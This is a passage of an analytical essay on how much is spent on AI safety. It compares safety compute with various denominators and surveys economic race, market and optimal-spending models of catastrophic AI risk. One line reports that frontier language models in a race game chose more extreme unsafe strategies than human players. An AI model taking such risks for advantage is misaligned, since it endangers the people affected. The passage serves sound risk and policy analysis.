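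| Open Philanthropy (2025) | $40 million in planned grants | None | None | Its other grants; other funders |
| British government (2023) | £100 million for one taskforce | None | None | Later budgets; other governments |

### What the denominator does to the safety share

Anthropic's accounts show how much the result can change when the safety work stays the same. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If half of this went to research, as OpenAI's compute spending did in 2025, and safety took 6% of that half throughout the period, safety research would have used about $270 million of compute in six months. Both assumptions could be wrong, and the estimate leaves out salaries, but it is good enough for a comparison.

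| Denominator | Amount | Safety share | Roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute, first half of 2026 (assumed) | $4.5 billion | 6% | 1 in 17 |
| All computing and infrastructure, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| All operating costs, first half of 2026 | $17 billion | 1.6% | 1 in 63 |
| All capital raised by June 2026 | $141.1 billion | 0.19% | 1 in 525 |
| Computing agreements for the coming decade | up to $807 billion | 0.03% | 1 in 3,000 |

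A company defending its record would choose the top row, and a critic might choose the bottom one. The first three rows at least compare spending over the same six months. The fourth compares six months of safety spending with all the money Anthropic had ever raised, most of which it hadn't spent. The last compares that spending with bills the company will pay over many years, when it will presumably also pay for more safety research.

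People often say that the world spends 1,000 times as much on AI as on AI safety, or even 10,000 times as much. We can test this with a rough estimate for 2025:

- The 604 technical safety staff would cost $121 million at $200,000 each.
- Glass.ai's 373 company staff would cost $187 million at $500,000 each, since these companies pay very well.
- Anthropic's safety compute would come to $220 million, if half of its $7.33 billion went to research and safety took 6% of that half.

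The estimated total spent on safety, based on guessed salaries, is about $530 million. It counts some company researchers twice, but it is probably too low because it leaves out safety compute at every other company and all the work of government institutes.

Stanford's figure for corporate investment in 2025, $581.7 billion, is 1,100 times the amount spent on safety, so the popular ratio of 1,000 to 1 is about right for the broadest total. The ratio is 540 to 1 using Stanford's figure for private investment in the United States alone, $285.9 billion, and about 270 to 1 using McKinsey's $145 billion. For Anthropic's research compute, the ratio of other work to safety work is only 16 to 1.

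The ratio of 10,000 to 1 looks too high. It would mean that the world spent $58 million on AI safety in 2025, less than half the estimated cost of the 604 technical researchers. Dividing Goldman Sachs's $7.6 trillion scenario for 2026 through 2031 by one year of safety spending gives about 14,000 to 1, but this compares six years with one. A better way to reach a ratio near 10,000 to 1 is to count only research on preventing people from losing control of advanced AI. If that research made up a tenth of the $530 million, the ratio would be about 11,000 to 1. This narrower measure is reasonable as long as anyone quoting the ratio explains what it counts.

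The ratio of 1,000 to 1 is a poor measure of how much AI developers prioritize capability over safety, because more than a third of Stanford's total is mergers and acquisitions, which pay for neither kind of research. Measuring safety's share of industry-wide compute would have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Most of the rest would never have gone to frontier research of any kind.

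Research compute seems the most useful of these denominators for catastrophic risk. Comparing a company's spending on safeguards with its spending on serving customers would make more sense for ordinary harm, but Anthropic's 6% includes neither kind of spending.

### The demand for a third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power would have fallen short of that share, and Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of it.

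The comparison is inexact because Bengio and colleagues were writing about budgets, which include salaries, and because "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic's definition of safety work. Suppose Anthropic's research budget is half compute and half staff. With safety at 6% of compute, it would need about 61% of staff spending to reach a third of the total. Glass.ai's count of 119 people makes that hard to believe, even if the true number is several times higher. Counting all the mixed work as safety would narrow the gap, perhaps considerably, but would also include a lot of work that makes models more capable.

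A company could raise safety's share of its research compute to a third in two ways, with quite different effects on risk. If Anthropic uses 100 units of research compute, 6 go to safety and 94 to everything else. It could move 27 units from capability research to safety, which would cut capability research by 29% and probably slow it down. Or it could leave capability research unchanged and raise safety compute from 6 units to 47, nearly eight times as much. This would increase its total research compute by 41%, to 141 units.

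The first way might give safety researchers more time before dangerous models arrive, while the second gives them more compute but no extra time. A rich company would find the second easier, as long as safety researchers could use that much compute well. They might not be able to, since Anthropic has said that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. Either way would meet the demand for a third, and Bengio and colleagues did not calculate how much each would reduce the risk.

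## Economic models of competing developers

How much a developer spends on safety depends partly on what its rivals do. Economists study this with *race models*, in which rival developers choose between speed and safety. The modeller specifies what a developer gains by winning and loses in a disaster, then looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. The modeller also has to assume how dangerous AI is, so we can't learn that from a race model. We can use one to work out what would have to be true for more money to raise the risk, and then look for studies that have tested whether it is true.

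### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

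A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut gains the team *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is larger than *en*.

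Teams that know more behave differently. A team that knows only its own capability chooses safety *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a narrow lead means little safety. For *μ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

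| Teams | Hostility (*e*) | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the danger in this model, except that adding teams can lower it when teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely. With a capability range of *μ* = 5 and hostility of *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

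The result about knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it may not hold generally. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a later model in which revealing capabilities to everyone reduces risk, unless the race is so fierce that skimping on safety almost guarantees a win.

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include money, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which extends it, treats capability as the speed that a firm's talent, money and other resources allow. On that reading, investment that adds the same amount to every team's capability does not change the risk, because all the scores rise together. Investment that doubles every team's capability also doubles the gaps between teams. With two fully hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, raising *μ* from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to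 42%. If the money then attracts three more teams, the chance returns to 67%.

So the effect of money depends on whether it widens the gaps between teams or adds new teams. We can count new companies, but Armstrong and colleagues did not try to estimate *μ*, which measures differences in capability relative to the head start a team gets by skimping on safety. They also assumed that a highly capable AI needs no more safety work than a weak one, which makes extra capability look safer than it probably is.

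### When compute gets cheaper

Jensen and colleagues dropped that assumption and modeled developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. They asked what happens when the price of compute changes, which is close to asking what happens when developers have more money to spend on it.

Suppose a developer uses *x* units of compute for safety and *y* units for performance. Its performance *p* and its safety *s* are then:

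- *p* = *B* × *y*^*β*
- *s* = *A* × *x*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

Here *s* is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so *s* = 9 means nine to one, or a 90% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a developer needs four times the compute to double safety or performance.

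The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. When *θ* is 0, higher performance doesn't make safety harder, and when it is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer does more safety work. *θ* can be negative if only safe systems perform well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe.

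Each developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner collects a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and every developer suffers a loss if there is a disaster. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, while in another version only the winner can.

Substituting the first formula into the second gives *s* = (*A*/*B*^*θ*) × *x*^*α* / *y*^(*θβ*). If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its odds of safety change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). They improve if *α* is greater than *θβ* and get worse if *α* is smaller. Jensen and colleagues found that the same condition applies once identical developers have adjusted to a new compute price and to each other. More expensive compute makes the race safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and otherwise cheaper compute does.

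#### An example with two developers

Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize worth 100, and a disaster would cost each of them 50. Let *α* and *β* both be 0.5, so that the cutoff for *θ* is 1. Choose *A* so that each developer starts with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, which makes the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster 19%. The price of compute then falls to a sixteenth of what it was. Solving for the new equilibrium gives:

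| | Price of compute | Spending on safety, each | Spending on performance, each | Safety share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* = 0.5 | 1 | 4.1 | 8.1 | 33% | 19% |
| *θ* = 0.5 | 1/16 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 23% | 12.5% |
| *θ* = 1.5 | 1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 50% | 19% |
| *θ* = 1.5 | 1/16 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 66% | 23% |

The safety share is a bad guide to risk in both cases. When *θ* is 0.5, it falls by ten percentage points while the race gets safer, because cheap compute lets developers do much more safety work for less money. When *θ* is 1.5, developers respond to the growing danger by moving money from performance to safety, but the risk rises anyway. Each developer buys about 19 times as much compute for safety, which multiplies its odds of safety by 4.3, but also about 10 times as much for performance, which divides those odds by 5.5.

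The example also applies if AI becomes more valuable. Only the payoffs relative to the price of compute matter, so making both the prize and the loss from a disaster 16 times larger would have the same effect on risk as making compute 16 times cheaper.

#### What we know about θ

Nobody has measured *θ* for the systems that might cause a catastrophe. Many experiments have tracked how performance improves with compute, so there is good evidence on *β*. Jensen and colleagues say that far less research has done this for safety. They cite results on a few safety benchmarks and a finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models grow. Those results are mildly encouraging, but chatbots that refuse bad requests are very different from systems that could escape human control.

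The value of *α* is also uncertain, and would be low if safety research depends mostly on people. If *α* were 0.2 in the example, the cutoff would fall to 0.4, and cheaper compute would raise the risk even at *θ* = 0.5.

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values, and the condition held each time. This is not a proof, and they describe such findings as robust observations about the model.

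### Funding one developer

Investors don't fund every developer equally, and cloud companies already give some developers special prices. One might hope to make AI safer by giving cheap compute to the most careful developer.

Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough subsidy to any one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. The subsidized developer's rivals can no longer compete, so it can use its cheap compute for safety rather than performance. This result depends on the prize for winning being fixed. If a stronger system is worth more even without a race, the developer still has a reason to keep improving performance.

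Smaller subsidies often do harm. If *θ* is not too low, making compute somewhat cheaper for one developer raises the danger at first, for the same reason that making it cheaper for everyone does. When one developer was twice as productive as the other and *θ* was high, halving the more productive developer's compute price was better than halving its rival's, but leaving both prices unchanged was better than either.

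Funding the more careful developer isn't reliably safer either. Jensen and colleagues first define a careful developer as one that thinks safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the rival thinks safety is much easier, subsidising the careful developer is better. If the rival is only somewhat more optimistic, subsidising the rival can be better. They then define a careful developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster, and find that subsidising the less careful one is better for many parameter values. Less careful developers reduce their safety work more when they fall behind, while the careful one keeps up most of its safety work even when a rival has the advantage.

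This weakens the argument that giving money to a responsible company must reduce risk. But every developer in the model wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would make winning worth less. A developer that cared about safety for its own sake might use the money differently.

Whether more money raises or lowers risk can also depend on the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With only a few firms, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, explained that the firms then have room to pay for both safety and speed. Above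 a critical number of firms, more resources raise the risk.

At that critical number, the expected value of achieving AGI turns negative for the firms. They keep racing even above that number because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris, a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. Determining whether we are past the critical number would require knowing the probability of catastrophe, and estimates of that differ enormously.

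### When customers pay for accidents

Ordinary harm gives developers a different incentive, because somebody usually has to pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The firms could be travel agencies, for example, that use the model as a chatbot. If an agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and a regulator may fine it.

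The agencies can reduce these accidents by training the AI further on their own data, and the provider can make the AI safer before it sells access. In the economic model, the provider pays nothing when an accident happens, but a safer AI saves the agencies money, so the provider can charge them more. This is a concrete version of Daniela Amodei's claim that safety is good for business.

A larger market leads to more investment in safety, because each improvement prevents accidents across more sales, but it does not reduce the total number of accidents. If quadrupling the safety data halves the accident rate, then under Tsoy's formula for the agencies' investment, the agencies collect four times as much data when the market is eight times as large. Accidents per use halve, but there are eight times as many uses, so total accidents quadruple.

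The provider may still invest less than would be best for the industry as a whole. Suppose a safety improvement would cost the provider 12 and save the agencies 20, but the provider could recover only half of that saving in higher fees. It would not make the improvement, though the provider and agencies together would gain 8. Competition pushes each agency to invest more than would maximise the agencies' joint profit, but it also leaves them less profit to invest.

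These results depend on the agencies bearing the cost of accidents. If outsiders bear it, the provider has nothing to charge for. Tsoy took the relation between data and errors from machine-learning research but did not measure what accidents cost real companies. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. Its results therefore don't show whether a larger market would make developers guard against a disaster that bankrupts everyone, including their customers.

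### A larger prize

If investors put more into AI because they expect larger profits, developers are competing for a larger prize. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated how a larger prize would change the speed that developers choose. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research, while the share for safety is fixed at 5%.

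Faster research leaves less time to learn about safety, so it usually raises the *hazard*, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe from any developer's AI ruins all of them. If no catastrophe happens, every developer keeps a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize *Π*. Developers that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

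A developer slows down only if an extra month of delay would remove enough hazard to be worth it. For *N* developers, Gan found that the reduction has to be at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three developers this comes to 8.3% a month:

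- 0.25% because a later payoff is worth less.
- 0.5% because each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds.
- 7.5% because a month's delay could cost it the prize.

If the same rule applied to all three developers, a delay would not change anyone's odds, and a reduction of 0.25% would be enough. The developers would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%.

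Gan also varied the size of the prize and kept everything else fixed:

| Prize compared with each developer's business | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 3 times as large | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 9 times as large | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

In this model, developers' speed depends on the prize relative to what a developer keeps if it loses. If the whole industry became ten times as valuable, with *Π* and *B* growing together, every payoff would be ten times as large and developers would choose the same speed. This result differs from that of Jensen and colleagues because Gan's developers don't pay for compute, which doubles every six months whatever they do. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same framework to study how a single developer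 divides its compute.

When all three developers in Gan's model had to spend 25% of their compute on safety, they raised the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe fell only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it fell to 4%. If companies met the demand to spend a third of their budgets on safety, risk might therefore fall much less in a race than under an agreement.

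Gan did not measure any of the numbers that determine the result. The 75% probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the prize's share of the industry's value and then chose *κ* so that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. If the probability is 25% instead, the prize explains less of the difference between a race and a common rule. Below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes racing developers spend half their compute this way, and surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%.

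#### Whether danger restrains the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that developers can slow down by themselves if the danger is great enough. In their model, two firms can change how fast they improve their AI at any time, up to a maximum speed of 1. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g* on the same scale. Both firms face a hazard whenever the leader's AI is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

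In the simplest version, the hazard is the same however far ahead the leader gets. Two firms that start level with safety can then advance no faster than safety does only if the hazard is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Racing at full speed is an equilibrium only if the hazard is at most (1 − *g*)*α*. If *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, these limits are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. If capability becomes more profitable and *α* rises to 3, the limits rise to 1 and 1.5. The hazard of 0.9 is then below the lower limit, so the firms race.

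Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker conclusion about danger. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs *I*, the system is safe with probability *π*, and a safe system earns the first player a prize *V*. An unsafe one costs both players *D*. Their expected payoffs, if the second player gets no part of the prize, are:

- First player: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
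- Second player: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *π* is greater than *I*/*V*, however large the loss. If *I* is 10, *V* is 100 and *D* is 1,000, a player will deploy a system with just over a 10% chance of being safe. A player without a rival would wait until the chance was about 92%.

A prize of 1,000 lowers the 10% threshold to 1%. If the cost of deployment also rose tenfold, the threshold would return to 10%, so the prize again matters only relative to another quantity, in this case the cost. Money a company has already spent on data centres isn't part of that cost, because the company can't get it back by waiting. Sharing the prize makes players more careful. If the prize is 100 and the second player receives 40% of it, neither player deploys until the system has at least a 50% chance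 of being safe.

The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one player holds back, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other, so one firm's restraint can lead to the other's, and a greater hazard makes restraint more attractive. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, but argues that it describes the choice before a race begins. Which model fits depends on whether developers can watch each other and react in time. Nobody has measured whether AI companies can, but Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer a firm can keep a new AI model secret.

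The results in both Gan and Tan also depend on the winner gaining much more than the others. Anthropic's dependence on its newest models suggests that a lead in today's market is valuable but brief. A lead in AI that can improve itself might last much longer, but we can't tell from today's sales whether it would.

### Experiments with people

Researchers have tested one part of these models in the laboratory. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and costs money, while an unsafe choice moves it forward by 1.5 and raises its risk of a setback. After a hidden number of rounds, the leader wins a prize, but a company that suffers a setback loses everything it has earned.

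*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race of this kind at three levels of risk. Participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Frontier language models playing the game used more extreme strategies than people did.

The experiments provide some evidence that competition makes people take risks. But a setback in the game hurts only the company that took the risk, so the experiments don't test how people behave when everyone would suffer, the situation Gan and Tan describe.

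The finding also complicates the result that wide gaps between teams make a race safer. Armstrong and colleagues counted only the winner's precautions, and a team with a large lead can take precautions and still win. If a trailing company can also cause a disaster, an investment boom that leaves some developers far behind could make the race more dangerous.

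## Economic models of how much to spend on safety

Race models describe how much competing developers would spend on safety. Other economists have modeled how much a society should want them to spend, given what people will pay to stay alive. Their models concern catastrophic risk, and most assume that spending on safety reduces this risk, but that each additional dollar reduces it by less.

### Jones's condition

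In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever happens and asks how much is worth spending to make it less dangerous.

A typical person in the model has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. After about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as spending rises. Otherwise people live out their lives, which are worth *V*, discounted by *β* because they lie in the future. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

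*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

where *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consuming *c*. At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption:

*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*

The left side is what a person loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is how far that dollar reduces the risk, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *c* × *u*′(*c*) gives Jones's condition:

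*x*/*c* = [−*δ*′(*x*) × *x*/*δ*(*x*)] × *δ*(*x*) × [*βV*/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*)]

The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of the spending, times the risk, times the value of the future relative to current consumption.

Jones first applies rough numbers to this. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and he guesses it is at least 0.01. At 0.01, spending 1% more would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, or around 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the effectiveness, the risk and this ratio gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

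The condition does not include the amount invested. That amount can change the answer only indirectly, for instance by making AI more dangerous or the future richer.

### Why Jones's answers are so large

Additional spending becomes less effective as the easy work gets done, so the full model replaces the 0.01 with a curve. In Jones's baseline, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Spending 10% of GDP a year for ten years would therefore cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and doubling the spending would cut it only to 0.625%. Jones calculates that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%.

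Jones drew 10 million random combinations of parameters, with risks between 0% and 2%. He found that 65.1% of them justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year, 33.1% justified spending nothing, and fewer than 2% justified an amount in between. For the US, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion, some 550 times the rough estimate of $530 million for worldwide safety spending in 2025.

The gap in the middle comes from the high value of life. In the baseline, the first dollar spent on safety returns $4.20 of benefit, and the return on each additional dollar falls to $1 only when spending reaches 15.8% of GDP. If the first dollar returns less than $1, the best amount to spend is zero. With Jones's other numbers unchanged, a risk of 0.23% justifies no spending, while a risk of 0.26% justifies spending 1% of GDP.

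These returns look much too high, because the March 2025 version of the paper seems to count ten years of benefits but only one year of costs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs each person nearly 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the life that remains after those ten years at about 122 years' consumption, so the reduction in risk is worth about 0.4 years' income, or about a quarter of what it costs.

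Solving the same model with all ten years of costs gives quite different answers:

| Risk without safety spending | Best yearly spending, Jones's method | Best yearly spending, all ten years of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

The result of the simple calculation also falls, from 1.8% a year to 0.18%. By a rough estimate, only about 15% of Jones's random combinations would still justify any spending.

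So Jones's conclusion that most scenarios justify spending 1% of GDP doesn't seem to hold for the risks he assumed, though it does for the median risks of 5% to 10% that AI researchers give in surveys. It can also hold at a risk of 1% if people care about future generations. When Jones added a future population as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a middle-aged American, his estimate of the best amount to spend rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With all the costs counted, the same change raises the estimate from zero to about 5%.

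Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He concedes that this may not have been the right amount. The sacrifice was also short, and 4% of one year's GDP spread over a decade is only 0.4% a year.

#### The number that matters most

In Jones's model, the initial risk, the fraction of it that money can remove, and the value of life affect the best level of spending only through their product. Halving any one of them therefore has the same effect, cutting the best level in Jones's calculation from 15.8% of GDP to 8.3%. The value of life is the least uncertain of the three. Jones considers values from $5 million to $15 million, and agencies have long experience of estimating it, but nobody has measured the risk from advanced AI or how much of it money could remove. The best level of spending therefore depends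 most on how much removable risk there is. With all the costs counted and half the risk removable, it rises from zero at a risk of 2% to more than 8% of GDP at a risk of 5%.

Better safety research doesn't always justify a bigger budget. When Jones assumed that spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the optimal spending fell from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because a smaller budget removed more of that risk.

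### Wealth and speed

Jones takes economic growth as given. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell ask whether faster growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the long run. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Aschenbrenner describes a "time of perils" in which people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

Wealth helps because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to a rich person, while staying alive matters at least as much. In Jones's model, with a 10% risk and all costs counted, doubling everyone's income raises the best share to spend on safety only from 15.8% to 17.6%, assuming a dollar of safety research achieves the same as before. But that buys more than twice as much research, and the remaining risk falls from 6.7% to 5.4%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call the resulting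 pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk first rises with economic growth and then falls. An economy that grows faster reaches the safer part of the curve sooner.

Faster technological progress can reduce risk even if nobody spends more on safety. Goff (2025) explains the underlying distinction between two kinds of risk. A *state risk*, such as nuclear war, lasts as long as a society stays at some level of technology. A *transition risk* comes from inventing something and disappears once people have invented it safely. Faster progress shortens the time spent under each state risk. Whether it also changes the transition risk depends on how the danger of experiments grows with their pace.

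Suppose a society must complete ten risky experiments to reach a safe technology, and that it faces a state risk of 1% a year until then. At one experiment a year, each experiment carries a risk of 0.25%. That figure might stay fixed at higher speeds, or it might rise in proportion to the number of experiments per year because people have less time to learn from each one:

| Experiments per year | Chance of catastrophe, fixed risk per experiment | Chance of catastrophe, risk rising with speed |
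|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 7.2% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 3.7% | 19.1% |

Faster experimentation is always safer if the risk per experiment is fixed, but if that risk rises with speed, the safest speed in this example is two experiments a year. More generally, faster growth raises transition risk when the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard (2PM, *Strategy*, 2026). Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may easily be high.

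#### When faster growth is not safer

The argument assumes that a dangerous technology already exists, which is probably true given nuclear weapons. If stagnation were perfectly safe, a society could avoid catastrophe by never running the experiments. The argument also assumes that someone will turn wealth into safety. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 version, faster growth can raise risk if policy fails badly enough, and rivalry between developers is an obvious way that could happen. Aschenbrenner adds that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows quickly with the size of the economy while the returns to research diminish rapidly.

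The benefit can also take a long time to arrive. Goff notes that acceleration may raise risk in the short term, and even shorten a civilisation's life expectancy, while lowering the chance that catastrophe ever happens. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's model, pointed out that the faster path seems to have a higher risk of extinction over the first 100 years. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period is temporary. According to a *Summary* of his paper *High risk, low reward*, he examined three arguments that it is, including the Kuznets curve, and found none convincing.

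For AI investment, the most important condition is that the acceleration be "sector-neutral", the 2024 version's term for everything speeding up together, including the work that makes technology safe. Spending a trillion dollars on chips and data centres does not speed everything up equally. The forum commenter cited two reasons to expect dangerous AI to gain more from such spending. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has argued that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and gets less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that unsafe AI benefits more from extra compute and is easier to divide among people working in parallel. If either is right, the growth models give a reason to want a richer world sooner, but little reason to want faster AI development in particular.

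### Where extra safety compute could come from

Even if a society knew how much safety it wanted, something else would have to give way to pay for it. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* asks what that should be for one developer under a regulator. At the start the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% to serve customers. The model covers the same period as Gan's race model, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over that time at the rate:

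d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × √(*x* × *K*)

Here *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and *x* is the share that goes to capability research. The factor *φ*(*F*) measures how much the current model helps with research, and rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, halving *x* slows progress to about 71% of its former pace. This would delay the end of the period by only about four months, because the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

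Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later hazard by the same proportion. Half of this learning needs no compute of its own, because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so tripling that share from 5% to 15% speeds up learning by only 37%.

The developer can take extra safety compute from its customers or from its capability research. Taking it from customers keeps new capabilities on schedule, but customers get less service until the period ends. Taking it from capability research delays each new capability, which gives safety researchers more time to work before it arrives. The delay also means that the world spends longer with models that are already dangerous and customers wait longer for better ones.

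Gan lets the regulator take 11.5% of the services that customers would otherwise have received during the 18 months. Using this at a constant rate raises safety's share of compute from 5% to 14.8% and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using most of it at the start cuts the probability to 51%. In that case, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at first, and the share returns to 5% once capability is halfway to its endpoint. Early safety work is better because it protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less because the models they give up are weaker. In growth models, by contrast, people tend to spend more on safety later, when they are richer.

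The same approach cuts a 25% initial probability of catastrophe to 14%, a 10% probability to about 5.3%, and a 5% probability to about 2.6%.

These results come from a scenario, not from measurements. Gan took the 75% from the AI Futures Project's worked example and used the same example to set the productivity of safety research, so that a 12-month pause would cut the probability from 75% to 40%. In the 25% case, a pause would cut it to 10%. The calculation shows how to divide compute if safety research works that well, but it doesn't test that assumption.

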